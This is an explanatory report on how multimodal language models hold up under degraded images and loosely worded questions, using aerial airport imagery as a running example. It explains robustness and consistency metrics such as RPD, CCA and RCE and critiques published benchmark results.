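# Robustness of multimodal language models to degraded images and loosely worded instructions

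## How a model answers questions about an image, and what robustness means

A multimodal language model takes an image and some text and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and charts, and answer questions about satellite images. Standard tests mostly pair sharp images with carefully written questions. In practice, the image may be hazy or blurred, and the question may be only half a sentence. Researchers who study robustness measure how much these changes worsen the answers and look for ways to reduce the effect. The most direct work on poor images and loose wording together is in Earth observation, the study of the ground from satellites and aircraft, so the example below is an aerial photograph of an airport.

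### From pixels to an answer

In most current models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a connector converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer.

In *GeoChat*, Kuckreja, Danish and colleagues (2023) built an early model of this type for satellite and aerial images. Its encoder cuts an image of 504 × 504 pixels into 1,296 square patches, 36 along each side, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The connector, a small neural network, maps each of these vectors to a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size that the language model uses for words. The patches and words then form one sequence. The encoder originally took images of 336 × 336 pixels, which gives only 576 patches. Kuckreja and colleagues enlarged the input because the coarser grid lost small objects.

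The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer open model family with the same three parts. The connector merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one "visual token", which compresses fine detail before it reaches the language model. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related arrangement in the Granite models. Image information can therefore enter the language model at several depths, so the simple chain is slightly idealised.

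The answer then comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. As *CoMa* (2026), a paper that adapts Qwen3-VL to building design, explains, the language model processes visual and text tokens jointly. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. With V for the visual tokens, Q for the question's tokens and a₁, a₂, … for the answer's tokens:

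p(answer | image, question) = p(a₁ | V, Q) × p(a₂ | V, Q, a₁) × p(a₃ | V, Q, a₁, a₂) × …

Fog changes the visual input (V), and rewording changes the question (Q). When the answer is a single number, a modest shift of probability from "7" to "6" is enough to change the answer.

### Where fog and wording enter

Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, describe how fog scatters light and lowers contrast, and how motion blur smears edges along the direction of movement. Min, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RemoteShield*, simulate cloud and fog in aerial images. Their program generates a soft cloud pattern from random noise, blends in a fog-coloured veil, weakens contrast, raises brightness and blurs the result. A single number between 0 and 1 sets the strength of all these effects. In an image of an airport, this can leave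 white aircraft on pale concrete under a white veil. The patch vectors shift as a result, and because the language model doesn't receive the pixels, it has to infer any detail the encoder failed to pass on.

Rewording a question changes the text tokens but not the visual tokens. It can still alter what the model extracts from the image, because the language model combines the two. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) plotted which image regions weighed most in the answers of Pythia, a 2018 system with an older design. For some rewordings of one question, Pythia put little weight on the relevant region and answered wrongly. This example covers one image and one system, so it shows only one way rewording might lead to wrong answers.

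Min and colleagues suggest that degraded images cause problems in the encoder, while colloquial questions cause problems in the language model. This is plausible, but their experiments measure answers and do not test where the errors arise.

### One question in four versions

Suppose the photograph shows seven aircraft on the apron, the paved area where aircraft park, and the question is "How many aircraft are on the apron?" Min and colleagues combine each version of the image (clean and degraded) with each version of the question (original and reworded). The four resulting versions of the task form a condition set. A matched pair is a clean input and one of its perturbed versions. The answers in the table are invented.

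| Version | Image | Question | A model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Sharp | How many aircraft are on the apron? | 7 |
| Image degraded | Thin fog | How many aircraft are on the apron? | 6 |
| Question reworded | Sharp | ok so the planes on the apron there, how many we got | 7 |
| Both | Thin fog | ok so the planes on the apron there, how many we got | 4 |

The correct answer is 7 in every row. The model's count is one too low with fog alone, correct with casual wording alone, and three too low with both. Someone who tested only the first and last rows would see the error but couldn't tell how much of it came from the picture and how much from the wording. The main results of Min and colleagues have the same limit, because they compare clean inputs with inputs in which both the image and the wording are perturbed.

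### Three tasks and their scoring

Counting aircraft is an example of visual question answering, in which the model gives a short answer to a question about the image. Scoring can be lenient. Kuckreja and colleagues note that one widely used set of satellite questions sorts counts into five ranges, including 1 to 10. Under that rule, "7" and "4" are the same answer, and the fourth row of the table would count as correct. Kuckreja and colleagues left counting questions out of their evaluation.

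In scene classification, the model picks one label for the whole image. A prompt in *Towards Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2025) lists thirty classes, including "parking" and "sparseresidential", and limits the answer to one word or a short phrase. The correct label in its example is "airport", and the explanation cites the terminal, aircraft, taxiways and aprons. Because several large cues support the same label, light fog over one corner of the apron may not matter much.

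Small errors in the output matter more in visual grounding, where the model must draw a box around the object that a phrase describes, such as "the small plane to the left". The model writes the box as text, using coordinates from 0 to 100 in GeoChat and from 0 to 1,000 in Qwen3-VL. One wrong digit can move an edge of the box far from its correct position. In GeoChat, writing 71 instead of 41 moves it by 30% of the image's width or height.

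Researchers score a predicted box by intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. If the correct box is 40 × 40 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right, they share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, it falls to 800 / 2,400, or 0.33. Kuckreja and colleagues accept a box when its IoU exceeds 0.5, and Min and colleagues report accuracy at the same threshold. For boxes of equal size, a sideways error of a third of the width lowers the IoU to 0.5, and for a small aircraft that is a few pixels. GeoChat's scores on clean images are consistent with this, at 2.9% for small objects and 21.7% for large ones.

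### Robustness and consistency

A model is robust if its score stays about the same when its inputs are perturbed. For example, a robust model that gets 70 of 100 clean inputs right will get close to 70 right on the perturbed versions. A model is consistent if perturbing an input doesn't change its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

A model that answers "5" to all four versions of the apron question is consistent but always wrong. Its score cannot fall because it is already zero. A score can also stay the same when the answers change. If a second photograph shows five aircraft, a different model might answer "7" and "4" on the two clean images and "6" and "5" on the two foggy ones. Fog changed both answers, but the model still scores one out of two because it is right about the first photograph when the images are clean and about the second when they are foggy.

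The remaining combination is high consistency with a falling score. The score can't change unless some answers do, but a few changes can lower it a lot. Suppose a model gets 62 of 100 questions right, and under fog it changes only 13 answers, all from right to wrong. It gives the same answer 87% of the time, but its score falls to 49, a loss of about a fifth.

Min and colleagues found something similar when they tested visual question answering. LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose model, gave matching answers to clean and perturbed inputs in 87.74% of cases, yet its accuracy fell from 62.32% to 48.69%, a loss of 21.87% of the clean score. Qwen3-VL-8B was less consistent, with matching answers in only 71.31% of cases, but more robust, losing 18.26% of its clean score. The study measured accuracy on a single deterministic answer and agreement on the most frequent of five sampled answers. This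 difference probably explains why LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by 13.6 points even though only 12.3% of its answers changed.

Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024), in *MM-R3*, call consistency necessary but not sufficient for robustness. This is right for a single question with one correct answer, because a model that is correct on all four versions must give the same answer each time. The claim is too strong for an average over many questions, since gains on some can cancel losses on others. Accuracy and consistency also diverged in their test of naming an object hidden behind a mask, where BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 were among the less accurate models but among the more consistent.

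In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) distinguish average performance under ordinary degradation from performance on the worst small change that an attacker can tailor to a particular model. This report is about ordinary degradation, such as fog or hurried typing, which is not tailored to any model.

### The assumption that the answer stays the same

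Every comparison of this sort assumes that perturbing the input doesn't change the correct answer. Suppose a dense cloud hides two of the seven aircraft. Only five are now visible, but the answer in the key is still 7. A model that counts the visible aircraft and answers "5" is marked wrong, while a guess of "7" is marked right and would be rewarded if the example were used for training.

The assumption can also fail on the text side. The clearest case is an underspecified question, which leaves out information needed to know what the user wants (for example, "how many?").

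Researchers have checked rewordings fairly closely. Min and colleagues verified every machine-written question by hand and revised those whose meaning had changed. In Shah and colleagues' dataset, annotators flagged 1,320 of 121,512 human rewordings (about 1%) as invalid, and other annotators wrote replacements.

Changing an image without changing its meaning is harder than rewording a question. Chou and colleagues had people judge 300 reworded questions and 300 restyled images, and the judges found 93% of the questions but only 86% of the images equivalent in meaning to the originals. For roughly one image in seven, a changed answer is therefore not clearly an error by the model. The image changes were artistic styles such as mosaic, so the 86% figure does not apply to fog. Min and colleagues fix their fog at a strength of 0.45 and say that the scene's content survives it, which is easier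 to accept for an airport terminal than for a light aircraft. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) includes masks that cover parts of the picture and may completely remove the evidence for the answer.

### Origins and kinds of evidence

The image side of the field goes back to ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of degradation, including fog, snow, blur and compression, at five severities each to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested classifiers, networks that only pick a label. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but the extra error caused by degradation, measured relative to AlexNet's, hardly improved. A companion set, ImageNet-P, recorded how often a prediction changed between nearly identical images, so this early work already measured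 the stability of answers separately from accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test degradations because they wanted to measure how networks cope with unfamiliar ones. In their main experiments, Min and colleagues instead perturb training and test data by the same procedure.

Shah and colleagues' dataset, VQA-Rephrasings, did the same for questions in the same year. Annotators wrote three rewordings for each of 40,504 questions about photographs. An ensemble of Pythia models had won the 2018 visual question answering challenge. Pythia averaged 54.20% accuracy on the rewordings but got the original and all three rewordings right for only 39.49% of the questions. Later work ran both kinds of test on multimodal language models. Usama and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C degradations to LLaVA-1.5, Chou and colleagues tested rewording and restyling separately on the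 same models, and Min and colleagues combined fog with rewording in one input.

Much of the evidence comes from controlled tests, which change one thing and keep everything else the same. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 models on 133 image alterations without changing the questions, so they could attribute a drop in accuracy to the image. Photographs and questions from real users contain faults that no experimenter would think to simulate, but the effect of blur in a real photograph is harder to isolate because there is seldom a sharp version to compare it with.

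Other studies examine the vectors inside the model. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same content as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and none answered consistently across the three. Consistency correlated with how similar a model's internal vectors were for the text and image forms, which suggests a mechanism but doesn't establish one.

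Training experiments change the model itself. Min and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on clean and perturbed versions of the same tasks with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They then compared the trained model with the original, and with copies trained on the same kind of data to imitate correct answers, to separate the effect of DPO from the effect of exposure to fog and loose wording during training.

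## How robustness and consistency are measured

For most measures in this field, a model answers a clean input and its perturbed version, and a program scores both answers. The measures differ mainly in what they compare the perturbed score with. Some only check whether the two answers match, regardless of correctness.

### Points lost and share lost

The simplest measure is the drop in percentage points:

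drop = clean score − perturbed score

In the test by Min and colleagues, EarthDial, a model for satellite images, answers 92.84% of the clean questions correctly and 79.96% of the perturbed ones. The drop is 12.88 points, or about 900 of the roughly 7,000 questions.

This is a net figure, because some answers improve when the input gets worse. Saxena and colleagues therefore split the drop into harmful flips (right on the clean input, wrong on the degraded one) and helpful flips (the reverse):

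drop = harmful flips − helpful flips

On MMMU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions with ten options each, mild degradations changed an average of 2.16% of answers from right to wrong (harmful flips) and 1.74% from wrong to right (helpful flips). Accuracy fell by only 0.42 points, although nearly 4% of answers flipped. A single comparison with these flip rates on the study's 532 questions would have a standard error of roughly one point, so a drop that small could easily be chance.

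Flip rates also need a stated denominator. For Qwen3-VL-8B on heavily upsampled images (enlarged by interpolation), Saxena and colleagues give a harmful flip rate of 32.4% in one table and 36.3% in another. The model gets 90.2% of the clean questions right, and 32.4 / 90.2 is 35.9%, so the denominator for the higher figure is probably only the questions the model first got right.

The relative performance drop (RPD) divides the drop by the clean score:

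RPD = (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score × 100%

For EarthDial this is 12.88 / 92.84, or 13.87%, so the model loses about one in seven of its correct answers. RPD helps when models start from very different levels, but dividing by the starting score can also reverse a ranking. In visual grounding, EarthDial falls from 31.65% to 27.60%, a loss of 4.05 points, and Qwen3-VL-8B falls from 53.95% to 49.35%, a loss of 4.60 points. On 2,000 test examples, Qwen3-VL-8B loses 11 more than EarthDial. Yet EarthDial's RPD is 12.80% and Qwen3-VL-8B's is 8.53%, so EarthDial looks about 50% more fragile because its starting score is lower.

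A model with a low clean score can also look more robust than it is, because a model that is mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose. Random guessing scores 50% on yes/no questions, for example. A model that falls from 55% to 50% has an RPD of 9%, and one that falls from 90% to 75% has an RPD of 17%. The first model has the lower RPD, but it now does no better than guessing, while the second keeps 25 points of its 40-point advantage over guessing.

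*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests Earth observation models on degraded images. One of them, LHRS-Bot, gets 35.72% of questions right on clean images and exactly 35.72% under seven of nine degradations. Its accuracy drops by less than 0.2 points on average. With accuracy that low, the likelier explanation for the small drop is that its answers hardly depend on the image, not that it is robust, though accuracy alone cannot prove this.

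RPD also shrinks when the clean score falls, which happened to one of the fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-VL-8B that Min and colleagues trained.

### Combining many degradations

A benchmark with a dozen or more degradations needs some way to combine the results. Li and colleagues define the average drop as the clean score minus the expected score over degradations:

average drop = clean score − Σ p(c) × score under degradation c

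Here p(c) is the prevalence of degradation c, the share of degraded images that have it. Nobody supplies real prevalences, so the published averages weight every degradation equally.

The expected drop in accuracy depends heavily on how the degradations are weighted. GeoChat classifies 65.85% of clean scenes correctly and averages 61.72% over twelve degradations, a drop of 4.13 points. Its accuracy drops by 17.17 points under motion blur (to 48.68%), 1.31 under haze and 0.59 under cloud. From these same results, the expected drop is 0.95 points for a user whose poor images are half cloudy and half hazy, and 8.88 points for a user whose poor images are half cloudy and half motion-blurred.

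Averages for different tasks may also cover different degradations. Li and colleagues include rotation, scaling and translation in their average for scene classification, but leave them out for question answering, captioning and grounding because these changes can alter what the image shows.

Saxena and colleagues add two measures to capture large drops that an average can hide. The worst-case drop is the largest drop across their 133 image alterations. The severe-failure rate is the share of those alterations that make the model lose more than a tenth of its clean score (an RPD above 10%).

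Qwen3-VL-8B's worst-case drop is 30.2 points on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the image. Its severe-failure rate there is 5.3%, or 7 of 133 alterations. On MMMU-Pro, its worst-case drop is smaller, at 9.0 points, but its severe-failure rate is higher, at 7.5%. This is largely because the threshold for a severe failure is a drop of a tenth of the clean score, which is 9.0 points on MMBench and 3.5 on MMMU-Pro.

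The worst-case drop depends on how harsh the test designers made the alterations, and adding alterations to a benchmark can raise it but not lower it. It is also the maximum of many noisy estimates, so it tends to be somewhat too high. Saxena and colleagues partly address the first problem by also reporting the worst drop among mild alterations, which is 8.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench.

Mean corruption error (mCE), which Saxena and colleagues take over from ImageNet-C, works with errors instead of correct answers. For each type of degradation, they add up a model's error rates over the severities and divide by the same sum for a reference model:

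CE = Σ model's error rate / Σ reference model's error rate

The mCE is the average of these ratios over all types. A value of 100% means the model makes as many errors as the reference. The mCE measures accuracy on degraded images and doesn't isolate the loss that degradation causes. Qwen3-VL-4B loses about 1.9 points on average over the 133 alterations on MMBench, and Qwen3-VL-8B loses about 2.5. The smaller model still has a worse mCE (77.5% against 70.8%) because it makes more errors to begin with.

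### How much the image contributes

A model can answer some questions about an image without seeing it. If a question asks what colour a banana is, "yellow" is a good guess. Fog can't hurt answers like that, and a test full of them makes any model look robust. To measure the effect, Saxena and colleagues run each test a second time with the images removed and calculate the visual gain:

visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy with no image

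Qwen3-VL-8B scores 90.2% on MMBench and has a visual gain of 48.2 points, so it still gets 42.0% right without any images. The relative corruption error (RCE) then expresses a drop as a share of this gain:

RCE = drop / visual gain × 100%

The model's worst drop of 30.2 points gives an RPD of 33%, which means the model lost a third of its correct answers. The same drop gives an RCE of 30.2 / 48.2, or about 63%, which means it lost nearly two-thirds of the benefit it got from having an image. An RCE of 100% means that the degraded image is no more useful to the model than no image.

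RCE divides by the visual gain, so a small gain can inflate it. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scores 31.5%, with a visual gain of only 7.1 points. Its worst drop is 7.4 points, which gives an RCE of 104%. Saxena and colleagues call such cases "truly adversarial" because the model scores lower with the degraded image than with no image. That seems too strong, because the difference is 0.3 points, or one or two questions out of 532.

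The same model's mean RCE over all alterations is −6.8%, as if degradation helped it, which corresponds to an average improvement of about 0.5 points. On MMBench, where the model's visual gain is 48.2 points, the same improvement would give an RCE of −1%.

RCE also depends on how a model behaves when the image is missing. A model that declines to answer scores close to zero without images, while one that guesses may score 40%. The first then has a much larger visual gain, and so a smaller RCE for the same drop, even if the two models interpret images equally well.

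### Agreement between answers

Unlike the measures described so far, cross-condition agreement (CCA) doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Min and colleagues compute it from sampled answers. When sampling, the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, so repeated runs on the same input can give different answers.

For each question, they draw five answers to the clean input and five to the perturbed input, and find the most frequent answer (the mode) in each group. The question scores 1 if the two modes match and 0 if they don't. CCA is the average over all N questions:

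CCA = (1/N) × Σ [1 if mode of clean answers = mode of perturbed answers, otherwise 0]

Suppose the five answers to the apron question are 7, 7, 6, 7 and 8 on the clean image, and 6, 7, 6, 6 and 5 under fog. The modes, 7 and 6, differ, so the question scores 0. Using the mode removes some of the randomness, but a bare majority then counts the same as five identical answers.

Two boxes almost never coincide exactly, so for visual grounding Min and colleagues compare overlap instead. They calculate the IoU of each of the five clean answers with each of the five perturbed ones and average the 25 results:

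CCA = (1/N) × Σ (1/25) × Σ IoU(clean answer m, perturbed answer n)

If an answer contains several boxes, Hungarian matching first pairs them one to one to maximize the total overlap.

Suppose all five clean answers put the 40 × 40 pixel box from the previous section in the same place. Under fog, three answers also put it there, and two put it 10 pixels further right, where the IoU is 0.6. Of the 25 pairings of a clean answer with a fog answer, 15 have an IoU of 1 and 10 have an IoU of 0.6, so the CCA is (15 + 6) / 25 = 0.84. This is an average IoU and does not mean that 84% of the answers matched. CCA values for boxes and text are on different scales, so they can be compared only within one task.

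Repeated errors can make up a large part of high agreement. LLaVA-1.5 has a CCA of 87.74% on satellite questions, so it changes its answer on only 12.26% of them. Its perturbed accuracy is 48.69%, so it is wrong on 51.31% of the perturbed questions. It therefore gives the same wrong answer both times on at least about 39% of the questions.

A model that says "yes" to every yes/no question has a CCA of 100% and an RPD of zero, much like the model that always answered "5". But its visual gain is zero, which shows that the images don't improve its accuracy. If "yes" is correct for 60% of the questions, the model scores 60% both with clean images and with no image.

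### The missing baseline

CCA can also make an unsure model look sensitive to fog when it isn't, because sampled answers differ even when the input stays the same. Suppose a model is unsure about the apron and answers "7" with probability 0.6 and "6" with probability 0.4, in clear weather and in fog alike. The mode of five samples is "7" with probability 0.68 and "6" with probability 0.32, so the modes of two separate groups of five agree with probability 0.68² + 0.32², or about 0.57. On questions like this, CCA would be 57% even though fog doesn't affect the model. If the model answered "7" with probability 0.9, CCA would be 98%.

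The same happens with boxes. If, in both conditions, three of the five answers are in the right place and two are 10 pixels off, 13 of the 25 pairings have an IoU of 1 and the other 12 have an IoU of 0.6. CCA is then 0.81, although fog again has no effect.

The remedy is to draw a second group of five answers from the clean input and calculate the agreement between the two clean groups in the same way. Only a shortfall below that baseline is evidence that the perturbation changed something. Min and colleagues define no such baseline, which makes some of their results hard to interpret. With very thin fog (strength 0.10), the grounding accuracy of the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B is 53.85%, almost its clean score of 53.95%, but its CCA is only 78.70%. Fog may have moved many boxes without pushing them across the 0.5 threshold, or the boxes may vary that much between samples even without fog.

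In MM-R³, Chou and colleagues gave each model the same image and question four times, then compared the agreement among those answers with the agreement among answers to reworded questions or altered images. The two baselines below show how much this comparison matters.

| Model and change | Same input repeated | Changed input |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2, question reworded | 58.58% | 36.71% |
| GPT-4V, different mask over an object | 37.21% | 34.37% |

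mPLUG-Owl2, an open model, becomes about 22 points less consistent when the wording changes. OpenAI's GPT-4V loses less than 3 points when the mask changes, and nearly all of its inconsistency is present even when the input stays the same. Without the first column, both models would look very sensitive to these changes.

Having models answer deterministically removes random variation between runs. Chou and colleagues ran BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 this way, and both scored 100% for consistency on repeated inputs, so their disagreement across rewordings must come from the rewordings. However, a single answer doesn't show how close the runner-up was. A tiny shift in probability can change the answer when "7" and "6" are almost equally likely, while a much larger shift may have no effect when one answer is far more likely than the other.

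### Scoring free-form answers

"Copper" and "they are made of copper" are the same answer in different words, so exact matching would count a disagreement where there is none. Chou and colleagues handle this with a sentence encoder, a model that turns each answer into a vector so that a program can measure how similar two answers are in meaning. They use four basic measures:

- Accuracy is the share of answers that contain the reference answer as a string of text.
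- Similarity to the reference is the average similarity between the model's answers and the reference answer.
- Consistency accuracy is the share of pairs of answers whose similarity to each other exceeds 0.7.
- Consistency similarity is the average similarity of those pairs, with no threshold.

If a model answers "copper", "copper" and "yes" to three wordings of one question, only one of the three pairs of answers agrees, so its consistency accuracy is 33.3%. A model that wrongly answers "stainless steel" all three times about a copper pot scores 100%.

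String matching and similarity can both produce wrong scores. String matching would count "It is not copper" as correct because it contains "copper". When the reference is "person" and the model outputs "baseball player", accuracy is 0 and similarity is 54.4%, although the answer may be good. Numbers are a particular concern for satellite questions, because a sentence encoder could well place the similarity of "There are seven aircraft" and "There are six aircraft" above the 0.7 threshold.

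Chou and colleagues then combine the four measures into an overall score. They average the two measures of correctness, average the two measures of consistency, and take the harmonic mean of the results:

overall = 2 × correctness × consistency / (correctness + consistency)

For LLaVA-1.5 on reworded questions, correctness is (31.01 + 62.85) / 2 = 46.93 and consistency is (48.47 + 63.99) / 2 = 56.23, so the overall score, their harmonic mean, is 51.16. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower value than an ordinary average does, but it can still hide a wide gap. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) reuses these measures to evaluate a method for making answers more consistent. In one result on masked objects, it reports a consistency accuracy of 89.91%, an accuracy of 32.50% and an overall score of 56.97. A model with 56.97 for both correctness and consistency would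 get the same overall score, even though it would perform very differently on each measure.

High consistency with middling accuracy is not always a fault on the masked-object task, because a reasonable guess at the hidden object can still be wrong. When people answered 100 of the examples, they mostly gave the same answer whatever the mask looked like, for a consistency accuracy of 95.0%, but their accuracy, the share of answers containing the reference word, was 66.0%.

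An earlier benchmark, MMCBench, measured consistency without reference answers. The benchmark is described in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, by Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), who asked models to describe images under 29 degradations and scored the captions in two ways. The first score is the similarity between the original clean image and the caption for its degraded version, calculated with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space. The second is the similarity between the captions for the clean and degraded images.

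Zhang and colleagues note that a model with consistently poor captions can do well on the caption-to-caption score. The image-to-caption score avoids this problem but also reflects overall caption quality, since a model that writes better captions for clean images will usually score higher on degraded ones too. The scale is also hard to interpret. The maximum is 2,900 (29 degradations at 100 each), and the best model, CogVLM, averaged 857. This is a similarity of about 0.30 per degradation, which is not comparable to getting 30% of the answers right.

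MiniGPT-v2 came last of the captioning models with 442, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its tendency not to caption degraded images. Declining may be the better response when an image is too poor to describe, but it counts as a failure under every similarity score.

### What a careful report would include

No single number covers accuracy, loss and agreement together. Readers need at least the clean and perturbed scores, because they can calculate the drop and RPD from these but can't recover the scores from RPD alone. To interpret agreement, readers also need its clean-against-clean baseline. The share of questions that a model gets right in both versions is also useful, because repeated wrong answers and lucky corrections don't raise it. This share equals clean accuracy minus harmful flips, which is 90.2 − 32.4 = 57.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B on heavily upsampled MMBench images.

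The table lists the full set of measures for EarthDial on satellite questions. A dash marks a value that Min and colleagues do not report in their main results.

| What to report | EarthDial |
|---|---|
| Number of matched pairs | About 7,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 92.84% |
| Perturbed accuracy | 79.96% |
| Drop | 12.88 points |
| RPD | 13.87% |
| Accuracy with only the image degraded | – |
| Accuracy with only the question reworded | – |
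| Accuracy with no image | – |
| Harmful and helpful flips | – |
| Share right in both versions | – |
| Agreement between clean and perturbed answers (CCA) | 82.87% |
| Agreement between two sets of clean answers | – |
| Margin of error for each figure | – |

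## Experiments with degraded images

In controlled tests, the loss of accuracy depends heavily on what the degrading program does to the pixels.

### How programs simulate fog and cloud

The standard equation for haze treats each pixel as a mixture of light from the scene and light from the haze:

observed brightness = scene brightness × t + A × (1 − t)

The transmission t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. The airlight A is the brightness of the haze, which comes from sunlight that droplets and dust scatter towards the camera.

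Li and colleagues simulate haze in satellite images by blending in a white layer at strengths from 20% to 60%. In the equation, A is then 1 (white) and t runs from 0.8 down to 0.4. At a strength of 40%, a pixel of apron concrete with a brightness of 0.70 becomes:

0.70 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.82

A pixel on a white aircraft beside it goes from 0.90 to 0.94. Both pixels get brighter, but the difference in brightness between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12, or from 51 to 31 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

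This removes little information, because anyone who knows t and A can solve the equation for the original value, 0.70, apart from rounding error. Blur is harder to undo because it averages neighbouring pixels, and many different sharp images have nearly the same averages.

A single value of t is a fair approximation for a view from above, where light from every part of the ground passes through about the same thickness of air. In a street photograph, t falls with distance. If t is 0.6 for a parked car, it is 0.36 for a car twice as far away.

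Cloud is patchy, so t has to vary across the image. Li and colleagues generate Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, and use a threshold to set how much of it becomes cloud. Min and colleagues add together random noise at several scales ("octaves") to get a soft mask with thick and thin patches. The mask sets how much fog colour each pixel receives.

The table follows two neighbouring pixels, one on the concrete and one on a thin aircraft wing, through the program's steps. The amounts are invented.

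| Step | Concrete | Wing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| Blend in 30% fog of brightness 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.885 | 0.140 |
| Cut contrast by a fifth around 0.60 | 0.716 | 0.828 | 0.112 |
| Add 0.05 brightness | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.112 |
| Blur, so that half the wing pixel's value comes from concrete | 0.766 | 0.822 | 0.056 |

Blur halves the gap at the wing but would hardly affect the middle of a large roof. One strength value controls all these effects, so the results can't show how much of the damage comes from fog rather than blur.

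Min and colleagues varied the strength of the fog in a test of visual grounding. The accuracy of the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 53.85% at a strength of 0.10 to 35.70% at 0.85. Almost half of that loss, 8.90 points, came between 0.50 and 0.70. The main experiments use a strength of 0.45, just below that range, so slightly denser fog could reduce accuracy much more than their results suggest.

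### Which changes do most damage to everyday images

Saxena and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They applied 42 kinds of alteration at three severities each, plus seven changes with no severity levels, such as flipping the image, for a total of 49 kinds and 133 settings. They tested 11 models from four open families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3) on 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a fifth of each set. Most of the published averages cover the nine models that answer directly and exclude the two that reason at length first.

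The table gives the average loss on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the families.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL: mild / medium / severe | InternVL3.5: mild / medium / severe |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Solarizing | 5.5 / 5.0 / 9.0 | 6.9 / 6.7 / 12.9 |
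| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Elastic distortion stretches and squeezes small regions of the image. Glass blur imitates a view through textured glass by swapping nearby pixels and smoothing the result. Solarizing inverts every pixel brighter than a threshold, so a white aircraft turns almost black.

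The largest losses for any model are 33.9 points from upsampling and 28.8 from elastic distortion. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", meaning they tolerate changes in appearance but not in the arrangement of pixels. They suggest that rearranging the pixels disrupts the small patches into which the image encoder divides the picture.

Upsampling does far more damage than shrinking an image to 15% of its size, which lowers InternVL3.5's score by only 9.7 points, even though enlarging an image by interpolation should not remove anything from it. Gemma 3 normally resizes every image to 896 × 896 pixels, which should nearly undo a plain enlargement, but its score falls by 32.1 points. The program may have enlarged each image and then cropped it to its original dimensions, which would leave only 1/36 of the scene at the highest setting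 (a factor of six). Saxena and colleagues blame interpolation artefacts, but they list only the scale factors, so the cause is unclear. If cropping is responsible, the benchmark's biggest loss comes from missing content and is weak evidence of spatial fragility.

Some of the on/off changes have a related problem, because they can change the correct answer to a question while the answer key stays the same. Flipping images upside down lowers scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting their colours by 10.1 and mirroring them by 6.9. Mirroring changes the correct answer to "What is on the left?", and inverting colours changes the answer to "What colour is the car?" Part of these losses may therefore come from correct answers being marked wrong.

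The 49 kinds of alteration include fog, frost, snow, rain and spatter, but Saxena and colleagues publish no separate loss for fog or rain. In their rankings, no weather effect is among the five most harmful alterations for any model on MMBench at any severity. Qwen3-VL-8B's fifth-largest loss is 1.8 points at mild severity, 5.2 at medium and 7.8 at severe, so no single weather effect can lower its score by more than that. The only individual weather figures are for mild snow on MMMU-Pro, which lowers Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 1.2 points and InternVL3.5-14B's by 1.5. With 532 questions, either drop could be chance.

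Reasoning at length before answering doesn't protect a model from degraded images. On clean MMMU-Pro questions, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scores 50.0% and the direct version 35.2%. Across all 133 settings, the thinking version loses 3.8 points on average and at most 23.1, while the direct version loses about half a point on average and at most 9.0. The thinking version still scores higher on altered images, averaging about 46% compared with about 35%. Its losses are larger probably because it gets more questions right by using the image, so a poor image lowers its score more.

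Model size made no consistent difference. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B both failed severely in 3.8% of settings, while InternVL3.5-4B had the highest rate, at 9.8%.

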